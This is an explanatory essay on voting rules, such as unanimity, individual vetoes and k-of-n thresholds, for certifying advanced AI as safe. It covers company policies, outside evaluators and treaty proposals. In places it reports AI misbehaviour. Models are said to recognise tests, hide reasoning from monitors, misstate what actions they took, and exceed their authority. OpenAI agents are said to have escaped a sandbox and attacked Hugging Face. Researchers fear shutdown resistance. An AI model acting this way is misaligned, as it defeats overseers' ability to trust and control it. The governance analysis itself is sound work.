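# Unanimity and individual veto rules for certifying advanced AI as safe

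## What does it mean to require unanimity, or to allow a veto, in certifying AI?

A unanimity rule and an individual veto are the two strictest ways for a panel of reviewers to decide whether an advanced AI system is safe enough to release. A unanimity rule requires every reviewer to approve, while an individual veto lets the release go ahead unless someone with the right to object does so. Voting theorists have long studied both rules, and juries and safety boards have used versions of them. They matter for AI because specialists disagree widely about how dangerous the most capable systems are, and someone has to decide on release despite that disagreement.

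Suppose a company wants to release a new model to the public, and five reviewers have read the test results. Four are satisfied. The fifth objects because she suspects that the model recognised the tests and behaved better than it would in ordinary use. The reviewers disagree despite having seen the same results, so whether the company may release the model depends on a rule, which should have been set beforehand, for how many of them must agree and what happens if they don't.

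### The basic terms

Certification here means a formal verdict that an AI system is safe enough for a stated next step, such as further training, use inside the company or public release. Reviewers often judge a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The developer writes the case, an internal or outside reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker then rules on it, though a regulator may both review and decide. The paper's illustrative sketch requires the chance that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths to stay below one in ten million per year.

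A panel can make two kinds of error. It can approve a system that is unsafe (a false approval) or refuse one that is safe (a false refusal). Both definitions depend on a safety standard, such as the one in that sketch, so two reviewers who agree on every fact about a model can still vote differently because one tolerates more risk.

Under a k-of-n rule, certification needs approval from at least k of the n reviewers. A simple majority of five is a 3-of-5 rule, and unanimity is an n-of-n rule.

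Whether a unanimity rule is strict or lax depends on the default, meaning what happens if the panel reaches no decision. Buhl and colleagues assume a system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise, so the model is not released if the panel can't agree. But if the model is already in use and withdrawing it takes all five votes, a single reviewer can keep it running. One way to avoid this is to make safety cases expire. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that covers only a set margin of later improvement in the model, beyond which the developer has to write a new one.

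### One abstention among five reviewers

Unanimity and the veto are the same rule when every reviewer holds a veto and votes yes or no. Although people often treat them as interchangeable, they differ when a reviewer abstains.

| Votes of the five reviewers | Unanimity rule | Individual veto | 4-of-5 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five approve | Certified | Certified | Certified |
| Four approve, one abstains | Refused | Certified | Certified |
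| Four approve, one objects | Refused | Refused | Certified |
| Three approve, two abstain | Refused | Certified | Refused |

If *a* of the *n* reviewers approve, *o* object and *s* abstain, unanimity requires *a* = *n*, while the veto rule requires only *o* = 0. The two rules give different results exactly when nobody objects and at least one person abstains. A veto is not always the strictest rule, and in the last row it is more permissive than the 4-of-5 rule. Taken literally, it would certify a system even if all five reviewers abstained, so a sensible designer would also require a minimum number of approvals.

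Reviewers may abstain for mundane reasons (the files came late, the subject lies outside their field, they own shares in a rival) or because they have doubts they cannot yet put into words. Under a unanimity rule, the developer must persuade every one of them. A veto puts the burden on the doubter, who must object, possibly against an employer or a friend. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, gave a reason to worry about that burden. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their words for the press but "express fear privately". This is one person's testimony about press statements, not votes, but if the same is true of review panels, silence is weak evidence of assent.

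### Standing, reasons and override

The word "veto" also covers several separate choices, and two people arguing about it may have different arrangements in mind.

A veto rule has to specify who may object. The right could be limited to panel members or extended to the engineers who ran the tests, a government institute, or any "credible" dissenter. If any credible dissenter may object, someone must judge credibility, and that person can block a veto by ruling that the dissenter isn't credible. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working not on safety but on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making a system do what its developers intend), said publicly that Coxon was right. A rule that admitted only safety specialists would have counted Hubinger's objection and ignored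 Coxon's, although they were making much the same point.

Veto rules also differ in whether an objector must give reasons. Under a bare veto, saying "no" is enough, while a reasoned veto counts only if the objector names a failure scenario, a test or some evidence. The reviewer in the example could easily do so, and the company could answer her. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, describes work of this kind in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). His colleagues examined the inner workings of a model, Opus 4.5, to estimate how much its awareness of being tested made its results look better, then found and removed a set of training data that had caused much of that awareness. Another reviewer who objected because she thought the whole industry reckless would give the company nothing to fix, though she could still be right.

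Finally, a veto may be absolute, or someone may have the power to override it. If the other four reviewers can overrule an objector by voting again, the rule is in effect 4-of-5 with a delay, because one objection postpones the release and two stop it. If only a board or a regulator can overrule the objector, an objection moves the decision to people who must then answer for it.

A veto would stop nearly everything if any employee could use it without giving reasons and no one could override it, but very little if only two named people held it, they had to give reasons, and the chief executive could overrule them.

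### Why the question arises for AI

By late November 2026, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were asking whether some of their companies' unreleased models could be released safely at all, according to an Axios report that Business Standard summarised. Most public proposals don't specify how many experts must agree that a system is safe. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, makes "broad scientific consensus" a condition for lifting a ban but gives no number. The number matters more because experts are not close to agreement.

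Several researchers grew more confident around the start of 2026. Leike wrote in January that he had never been so optimistic about alignment. His main evidence was automated auditing, in which one AI model puts another into a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and a third model grades the behaviour. Anthropic's models from September and November 2025 did much better than those from May. Leike calls the method very imperfect, and Anthropic was testing its own models. Also in January, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports Dalrymple's new estimate and that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in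 more speculative alignment work.

Garriga-Alonso argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that models pick up a sense of good and bad from human text and that further training pushes them towards the good. He found it hard to make them dishonest by instruction alone. In one experiment he cites, a simulated trading agent committed insider trading under pressure, but the misconduct fell to nearly zero once its instructions strongly discouraged it. He answers the objection that current models are too weak to attempt a takeover by saying that researchers can read the models' written reasoning and have never found them scheming for one. This answer depends on that reasoning being honest. In the November report, Axios's sources said that some advanced internal models had shown signs of concealing their reasoning or of producing explanations that satisfied human monitors. Business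 Standard does not name those sources, so the report weakens Garriga-Alonso's premise without refuting it.

Others have not been reassured. In September 2026 Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The same month, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The foundation called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), Christiano estimated the risk at 4% over one year and 15% over three, and said these were subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that later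 in the year he told an audience in Toronto there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He may have meant 15% by "high", but a panel that recorded only yes or no votes would give no way to tell.

Firm sceptics include Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks fears of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown. He sees a greater danger in a few owners controlling AI and, through it, what everyone reads. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) presents his view alongside the warnings of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Another sceptic, Gary Marcus, a researcher and frequent critic of the industry, accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks and biological weapons but sees no credible near-term route to extinction.

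These figures measure different things. Dalrymple's concerns extinction, Hubinger's has a ten-year limit, and Christiano's concerns loss of control. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), no scientific method exists for working out such odds, so a panel cannot reach agreement by calculation.

The disagreement is narrower than the numbers suggest on the question a panel would face most often, which is whether to release a current model. Hubinger says that current models pose a "low" risk, but he worries about superintelligence that emerges once AI systems improve their successors. Leike, though optimistic, calls aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes a position in between, arguing that models have become better aligned as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher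 stakes. Reviewers with these opinions might all approve the public release of today's model and then split over letting it do research on the next one, so a certificate has to name the step it covers.

The other reason for strictness is that a false approval may be irreversible. A company can withdraw most faulty products, but researchers fear that a sufficiently autonomous AI system could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist a shutdown, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Christiano worries that if AI takes over AI research entirely, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the past decade did, and people could lose control for good before they understood what they had built.

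Suppose a panel puts the chance that a system is unsafe at 5%. On average, approval then causes 5% of the harm that an unsafe release would do, and refusal gives up 95% of the benefit that a safe release would bring. Refusal is the better choice if the harm is more than 19 times the benefit. A flaw that engineers can patch within a week may well fall short of that. Permanent loss of control would easily exceed it, but would also justify refusal at a probability of one in a million, and a panel that reasoned this way about every system would never certify any.

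Much of the dispute is therefore about whether people would get a second chance. Garriga-Alonso believes that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, because progress is smooth and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. In Liron Shapira's interview *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, Zack Korman, a security specialist who worried about AI catastrophe in 2016 but has since changed his mind, argues similarly that security failures will do damage short of extinction and that people will then have a chance to stop. Shapira replied that he could not see who at the AI companies has the power to stop. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older essay, anticipated the difficulty this creates for a panel, which is left with evidence so ambiguous that it must either gamble on deployment or block it.

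### The main case for strict rules, and the main case against

The argument for requiring unanimity or allowing a veto is that one reviewer may see a danger the others missed. Reviewers have different skills, and a serious flaw may fall within only one reviewer's field. A specialist in biological weapons, for example, would recognise a dangerous answer that four software engineers read as harmless. Under majority rule the engineers would outvote her, even though their approvals contain no information on this point because none of them could have noticed the problem. Strict rules also help when pressure pushes all the votes the same way. Coxon describes Anthropic as a company that understands the stakes and presses on because it believes that nobody else will act responsibly. Four reviewers who shared that belief might approve a system for the same bad reason, and a single reviewer who did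 not share it could block the approval.

The case against letting one member block certification is that this member may be wrong or have an ulterior motive. Such a panel in effect adopts the judgement of its most worried member, and the larger the panel, the more worried that member is likely to be. If that member thinks nobody should build such systems at all, no test result will change their mind and the review is a formality. A member may also block to win a concession, build a reputation or help a competitor, and a rule that doesn't require reasons gives colleagues no way to find out. Refusing certification can also do harm by withholding a useful medical or defensive tool, or by handing the market to a less careful company that never submitted to review. TVW reports a related complaint from sceptics of AI doomsday warnings, that such warnings could lead to regulation that favours the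 largest firms over smaller competitors. Anyone who shares LeCun's fear of centralised control would see a small group with the power to block every new system as one of the dangers.

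## Who can block an advanced AI system today, and what has been proposed?

Of the rules that leading AI companies apply to themselves, one of OpenAI's comes closest to an individual veto. It covers training rather than release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, contains guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any such run on a frontier model continues. It calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

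### OpenAI's veto over training runs

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by the journalist 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure for approving a training run. The team that wants to train the model first writes a safety case. It must explain how it will avoid rewarding bad behaviour, for instance by repairing tasks on which a model could cheat. It must also show that the sandbox (the sealed computing environment) will contain the model and that live monitoring will catch known kinds of misbehaviour. A colleague then writes a dissent report, which looks for flaws in the case and assesses the risk separately, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders then review the case. They include the head of the research department or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

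Suppose a colleague writes in the dissent report that nobody has tested the sandbox against the newest version of the model. The team can run the test or argue that an older test is good enough. If the head of safety finds that argument weak, she can stop the run even though the other two leaders accept it. The colleague cannot stop the run, but the leaders now have a specific problem to consider and a written answer to judge.

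It is less clear what happens when a leader doesn't respond. If the chief scientist is travelling and never opens the file, an individual veto would let the run start, while a unanimity rule would make it wait. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz lists this step as "Approvals by senior leadership", which suggests unanimity, whereas the Chinese reports describe a right to veto. OpenAI does have a rule for alarms during a run, which pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. It would be consistent to treat an unanswered safety case the same way.

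One of the three leaders may also be judging their own project. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), the senior leaders of a training run, such as the head of research, should answer for its safety case and for any incident, and OpenAI wants this to count in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to be careful, but they also want the run to succeed. The more independent checks therefore come from the head of safety and the chief scientist, though both are also OpenAI employees.

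None of these accounts mentions a duty to give reasons, an appeal, or anyone who can override a veto. Even without a formal override, a company can replace the person who objects. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 who had raised concerns about new model designs that might be harder to understand or control. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for speaking out, but the researchers dispute this. None of them is known to have held a veto, but the reported guidelines include no protection for a leader who uses one.

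OpenAI was already applying the guidelines when it published them, and expected to revise them over the following weeks. Some of the systems involved were running by November. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system that checks whether a research job may keep generating output from a model. Researchers must link every job that involves AI agents to an approved safety case. When Control Room receives an instruction to stop a job, the model stops generating output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room goes down, every request is denied. The software, at least, therefore refuses by default, and a leader's veto would not depend on the training team's cooperation.

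*Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) tries to make it possible to check whether that amounts to control. McKee defines control as existing only if somebody can spot serious trouble, contest a decision, halt the system and undo what was decided, and would face consequences for failing to act. He argues that outsiders can verify a claim of control only if it comes with a named person, a date, a number and a stop that somebody has used or tested. Control Room includes a number. OpenAI has given job titles for the leaders' veto, and the September reports don't mention it being used or practised in a drill.

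### Who decides on release

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI says these guidelines cover neither internal deployment, meaning use by its own staff, nor external deployment to customers. For both, the company has its Preparedness Framework, a policy for the most serious risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. An internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the result. When OpenAI (2026) published a second document in May to meet Californian and European law, it confirmed that this framework remained the foundation of its approach.

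The advisory group cannot block a release. If every member recommended against one and the chief executive wanted it, the release could still go ahead unless the board stepped in.

OpenAI's more recent description is looser still. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. Taken literally, "may" lets the company choose which cases the group sees. The wording could be careless, since the framework is still in force, but a panel would need to know whether review is compulsory.

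The committee has more power than the advisory group. *The OpenAI Governance Transition*, an account of the company's 2025 restructuring on the Effective Altruism Forum, states that the committee can veto any model release. The veto belongs to the committee as a whole rather than to each member. In November 2025 it had four part-time members. If they decided by simple majority, three would have to agree to block a release, so a member who shared Christiano's estimate of a 15% risk of losing control within three years would have to persuade two colleagues to block it.

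Lower-level employees can only try to persuade those above them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, DT Next's reprint of a New York Times investigation, two employees had emailed top executives months earlier to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said no new security measures followed. A spokesperson said OpenAI takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

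Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, argues that the company's nonprofit parent must answer for how it handled the incident. The state attorneys general who approved the restructuring had secured commitments on decisions of this kind, such as how to test an unreleased model, whether to supervise it, and how soon to resume after a failure.

The autumn rules would have helped the two employees somewhat. Control Room covers evaluations as well as training, so a test like the one in July would now need an approved safety case, and a warning about monitoring would be an obvious objection to that case. But neither employee would have had a veto, so one of the senior leaders would have had to take up their concern.

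### How OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, in a report quoted by Mowshowitz, attributed the decision to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and did not always tell users truthfully which actions it had taken. Jain said it was also more likely to exceed its authority, going ahead without asking permission and sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

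OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and use it for later versions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, played down the decision to hold the model back, saying on television that this was normal business and that the model would not have been good for users. In its November post, OpenAI presented the decision as an example of holding back a model that needs more time to meet the company's safety standards.

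These accounts explain why OpenAI refused, but not how it reached that decision. They mention no vote, no veto and no recommendation from the advisory group, and they do not name who made the final decision. The September veto could not have been used, because it covers training runs.

The case does count against one argument for strict rules, that a company will never stop itself unless somebody holds a veto. OpenAI refused without any known veto. But the evidence was easy to agree on, since the model scored worse than its predecessor on the company's own tests. OpenAI also gave up fairly little by refusing. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and Mowshowitz, who welcomed the decision, wrote that the company could get by if it skipped a version. The decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do if the model had scored better than its predecessor, a rival had just overtaken the company, and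 one reviewer suspected that the model had recognised the tests. The number of people who must agree matters only in such a case.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's equivalent policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy. If both had to agree, this was a unanimity rule with two voters. The company informed its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects some of the directors, but did not need their approval. An arrangement like this can provide little independent judgement even with a strict voting rule, because one of the two people works for the other. The company has since rewritten the policy.

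Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, uses a safety case for models that reach a "critical capability level", such as the ability to seriously help with a cyberattack. General release follows only if "the appropriate corporate governance body" finds the case adequate. As with OpenAI's training runs, the burden of proof falls on the people who want to release the model. The phrase does not specify how many members of that body must agree, or whether one member could block the release.

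Some pauses have also been executive decisions. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incident. A company that pauses by its own choice can resume without any outsider's consent.

### What outside evaluators and governments can do

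Outsiders have gained much more access since the summer of 2026, though hardly any power to block. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives their terms. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will put a team of six inside the company for four months. They will check four claims:

- that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions;
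- that strong tests do not bring out subversion;
- that models have not attempted it during internal use;
- that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. The other two organizations are Transluce and Goodfire.

The assessors test and report, within limits on what they may publish. The terms that Mowshowitz quotes give them no right to stop a run, so their influence on a decision would be indirect. OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases, so if Apollo found a model hiding its intentions, the head of safety could use the finding to veto the next run. If no leader acted on it, Apollo could still publish, and the embarrassment might lead OpenAI to stop, though later than a veto would have.

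Anthropic has gone further, giving METR's staff what Mint calls "employee-like access", including office space, hardware and internal tools, although it excluded some subjects, such as the design of its models. An evaluator embedded on these terms may know as much about a safety problem as any employee but, like an ordinary employee, cannot block a release.

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models by agreement with the companies, and neither has the legal power to forbid a release. The European Union's AI Act goes partly further. It lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but companies don't need the Commission's approval beforehand. A recall power is of limited use against the danger that worries the most pessimistic researchers, a system that nobody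 can withdraw. Much of that danger would arise inside the company, and the document OpenAI wrote to comply with such laws covers internally deployed models only in some cases.

A court could also intervene. In September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until a third party had approved its guardrails. Mowshowitz wasn't sure the lawsuit had merit. If it succeeded, a judge would in effect require certification for one product, and the court or the parties would still have to decide who could certify it and by what vote.

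Anthropic has promoted a federal law that would make a halt possible but difficult. Rob Wiblin describes a leaked draft in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The Commerce Secretary would have to personally approve a detailed case and take it to a single federal court in Washington. The government would have to show that the risk was imminent, explain specifically how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would decide without deferring to the regulator. Any order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its whole case again.

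The draft requires unanimity to stop a model rather than to allow it. The secretary and the judge must both agree, so either can keep the model running by declining. Models are allowed by default, and each order to stop one expires after 45 days. Wiblin objects that even a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year might not meet the draft's test of a "present or impending" risk. The hurdles have some merit, since an official who could halt any company without a judge's approval could use the power against a firm that had displeased the government. That concern would justify court review, but it does not obviously justify the short expiry, which would work against the government even when its first order was right.

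Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Mowshowitz's favorable account of the plan mentions no voting rule. Members would vote on how strict to make a standard, not on whether to release a model, so giving each one a veto would be counterproductive. Any company could block a requirement it found too expensive, and the least cautious member would in practice set the level for all three.

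OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, also does not specify who would vote. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set capability threshold, and the limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grew. InfoCom notes that the proposal does not settle how anyone would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell when a model had reached a limit. OpenAI favours combining other tests with a measure called perplexity, which records how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, but its published figures come from internal code, so nobody outside can verify them. OpenAI's earlier plan, from September, supported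 international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, but it did not specify who would vote either.

### Proposals for more vetoes inside companies

In 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which gave roles to four groups: the team that measured the risks, the advisory group, the leadership and the board. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz proposed something close to unanimity, with all four having to sign off on a potentially risky deployment or a decision to continue development past a checkpoint. He also wanted each group to have a "big red button" to halt things immediately in an emergency, until people had given the matter due consideration.

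A group could hold up a sign-off by never replying, but it would have to press the button to trigger a halt, which would be temporary. Mowshowitz thought this arrangement would have prevented the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers could advise but not veto. He added that a group could disagree without treating every disagreement as grounds for a veto, and that the company could easily ignore the scheme if it was not committed to it.

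He also left open how each of the four groups, which all have several members, would vote. If the advisory group signed off by majority, a lone doubter in it would be as powerless as before, but if sign-off required all its members, each of them would hold a veto over the company.

By September 2026 OpenAI had adopted part of the idea, but only for training runs. Mowshowitz approved, but noted that the three leaders with a veto all sit at a similar level of management. He would add the board and ordinary members of the technical staff, and he wants many veto points at every stage from training through use to release. The Hugging Face warnings support including technical staff, since the people who saw the problem could not act on it. He also doubts that the September list, even if fully carried out, would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Giving more people the right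 to object would not fix that if none of them knew what adequate evidence would look like.

McKee recommends starting smaller. He examined fifty older mechanisms for controlling dangerous or powerful activities and found that almost every one began as a single rule at a single point, which one party adopted without waiting for the others. On this view, a laboratory could act without a treaty or common standard. It could name the person who answers for each consequential decision, give a supervisor the authority to stop work, and publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. Contracts, an independent body and legislation could follow. Proposals for industry standards can stall while each company waits for its rivals, and this approach avoids that problem. However, a company could also drop a rule that it had adopted alone.

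### Proposals for lifting a ban

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there is strong public buy-in and "broad scientific consensus" that the work can be done safely and controllably. The ban would stay if either condition were unmet, so public opposition could keep it in place even if scientists agreed that a design was safe. No individual would hold a veto, however, because a broad consensus can exist while some people still dissent.

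Critics can fairly object that nobody has defined "broad consensus". Imagine a poll of 100 qualified scientists in which 85 call a system safe, ten are undecided and five call it dangerous. The share in favour is 85%, or 94% if the undecided are left out, so whether the system met a 90% threshold would depend on how the organisers treated abstentions. The result would depend even more on who counted as qualified, since people who build the systems might answer very differently from people who study their dangers. And if the most convincing proof of safety could come only from building the system, a ban on building it would prevent the consensus that is supposed to end the ban.

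Supporters can reasonably reply to the complaint about numbers that an open letter is meant to establish who carries the burden of proof, and that thresholds belong in the law or treaty that follows. The vagueness also doesn't matter yet. Some serious researchers put the chance of catastrophe at anywhere from a few per cent to well over ten, while others dismiss the danger, so there is no consensus that superintelligence is safe on any plausible reading of the phrase. The reply is weaker for the future, because the definition would start to matter when opinion was close to the threshold, and by then companies with billions at stake would be arguing over it.

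Older institutions have defined consensus without a percentage. The International Organization for Standardization describes it as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, and notes that this need not mean unanimity. Under a definition like that, a determined group of specialists could block a finding that superintelligence was safe, but a single eccentric could not. A chair would still have to decide which groups were important and which issues substantial, and in a close case that ruling would determine the outcome.

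In November 2025, the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction, drafted an international agreement. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence until development could proceed without catastrophic risk. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what outside analysts estimate for GPT-4, and monitor runs above a hundredth of that limit. It would also prohibit some research and track specialised AI chips, since the two countries would not trust each other to comply.

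In a regime of this kind, raising the limit amounts to certification, and states would hold the votes. Scientists might advise them, but governments could vote for other reasons. If both leading powers had to consent, each could veto any relaxation, and deadlock would leave the ban in place, which is the cautious result. Deadlock would also suit whichever country was behind in AI, which could refuse to raise the limit for as long as its rival stood to gain more. A majority vote would prevent one country from blocking a change in this way, but an outvoted power might leave the regime.

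Unlike a reviewer who loses a vote on a company panel, the United States or China could leave a treaty and build the system alone. A treaty that makes its ban too hard to lift might therefore lose the members whose compliance matters most. Drafters could make the ban easy to tighten and hard to loosen, and require long notice of withdrawal so that other members have time to react. They would still have to specify what majority could loosen it, because a phrase such as "broad scientific consensus" does not set a threshold.

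## How reliable is a panel that must be unanimous?

A panel's error rates depend on how many reviewers must approve, how often each reviewer misses a real danger, and how often each objects to a safe system. Suppose seven reviewers each miss a danger 30% of the time and wrongly object to a safe system 10% of the time. These rates are invented to show how the rules differ. Assume for now that all seven vote and that they vote as they judge, although reviewers who know that one objection blocks approval may not. Assume also that their mistakes are independent, so one reviewer's miss doesn't make another's more likely.

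### Seven independent reviewers

When nobody abstains, a unanimity rule and an individual veto give the same result. An unsafe system gets through only if all seven reviewers miss the danger, a probability of 0.3⁷, or about one in 4,600. A safe system gets through only if none of them objects, a probability of 0.9⁷, or 48%. The panel therefore refuses 52% of safe systems, even though each member would refuse only 10%.

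For any other threshold, let *p* be the chance that one reviewer approves, which is 0.3 for an unsafe system and 0.9 for a safe one. The chance that a k-of-n rule certifies the system is then

P(certified) = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) counts the ways in which exactly j of the n reviewers can approve. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, used this formula for committees that accept or reject business projects. Under a 6-of-7 rule, for example, an unsafe system can win all seven votes or lose exactly one, and there are seven ways to lose one. The total is 0.0002 + 7 × 0.3⁶ × 0.7, or about 0.4%.

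| Rule | Unsafe systems certified | Safe systems refused |
|---|---|---|
| All seven (unanimity) | 0.02% | 52% |
| Six of seven | 0.4% | 15% |
| Five of seven | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Four of seven (simple majority) | 12.6% | 0.3% |

A panel that must be unanimous approves very few unsafe systems, but it refuses 52% of safe ones. Allowing one objection reduces that share to 15%, but the panel then approves 17 times as many unsafe systems.

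The size of the panel matters as much as the threshold. At the same assumed rates, the three OpenAI leaders who can each veto a training run would together pass 2.7% of unsafe runs and stop 27% of safe ones. A 5-of-7 panel would pass 2.9% of unsafe runs and stop only a tenth as many safe ones. A company that can find seven competent and independent reviewers would therefore do better to use a 5-of-7 panel than to give three of them a veto each.

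Reviewers can also work in sequence, with each receiving the file only after the previous one has approved it. Sah and Stiglitz call this a hierarchy and show that it accepts the same projects as a unanimous committee, but with a different number of reviews. In the example, a sequential panel needs on average 1.4 reviews to decide on an unsafe system and 5.2 to decide on a safe one, rather than seven each time. It avoids a large share of the reviews only if most of the systems are unsafe.

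### How the cost of a mistake sets the threshold

Which rule in the table is best depends on how much worse it is to certify an unsafe system than to refuse a safe one. Suppose it is R times as bad, and half the systems that reach the panel are unsafe. A rule's average loss is then proportional to the score R × (false-approval rate) + (false-refusal rate). At R = 20, six of seven scores 0.23, against 0.53 for unanimity and 0.60 for five of seven. At R = 1,000, unanimity scores 0.74 and six of seven 3.9. At R = 3,000, unanimity scores 1.18, which is worse than the 1.0 a panel would score by refusing every system without reviewing it.

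The exact boundaries depend on how much a given set of votes should change the odds that the system is safe. A reviewer is three times as likely to approve a safe system as an unsafe one (0.9 against 0.3), so each approval multiplies the odds by three. A reviewer is seven times as likely to object to an unsafe system as to a safe one (0.7 against 0.1), so each objection divides the odds by seven. Seven approvals multiply the odds by 3⁷, or 2,187. Six approvals and one objection multiply them by 3⁶ ÷ 7, or about 104, and five approvals and two objections multiply them by about 5.

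If a panel starts from even odds that a system is safe, it should certify whenever the odds after the vote exceed R. Six approvals and one objection are enough if R is below about 104, and even seven approvals aren't enough if R is above 2,187. Unanimity is therefore the best rule only if R is between about 104 and 2,187. Requiring six of seven approvals is best if R is between about 5 and 104, and requiring five is best if R is between about a quarter and 5.

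Sah and Stiglitz derived a general inequality for when a committee should require unanimity, which gives the lower bound of 104 with these numbers. It omits the upper bound because they set aside, in a footnote, the case in which the committee should reject everything. That case matters much more for AI than for investment. Anyone who judges the harm from a permanent loss of control to be a million times the benefit of a release would reject even a system that a panel of seven approved unanimously. They would need better tests or more reviewers before voting made sense.

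The boundaries shift with the share of unsafe systems. If only 5% are unsafe, the odds that a system is safe start at 19 to 1 and each boundary is 19 times higher, so unanimity is best for an R between about 2,000 and 42,000. A company that mostly submits safe models therefore has a fair argument for a laxer rule, provided there is evidence for the 5% besides its own belief that its models are safe.

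The values of R for which unanimity is best also depend on the size of the panel. Unanimity among three reviewers is best for an R between about 1.3 and 27, and among eleven for an R between roughly 8,400 and 177,000. Sah and Stiglitz proved, using a standard approximation, that the best threshold rises as a committee grows, but more slowly than the committee does. At R = 50, the best rule is five of five, six of seven, eight of nine or nine of eleven, depending on the panel's size. Whatever the stakes, a designer who keeps adding reviewers and still requires unanimity will eventually set the threshold too high.

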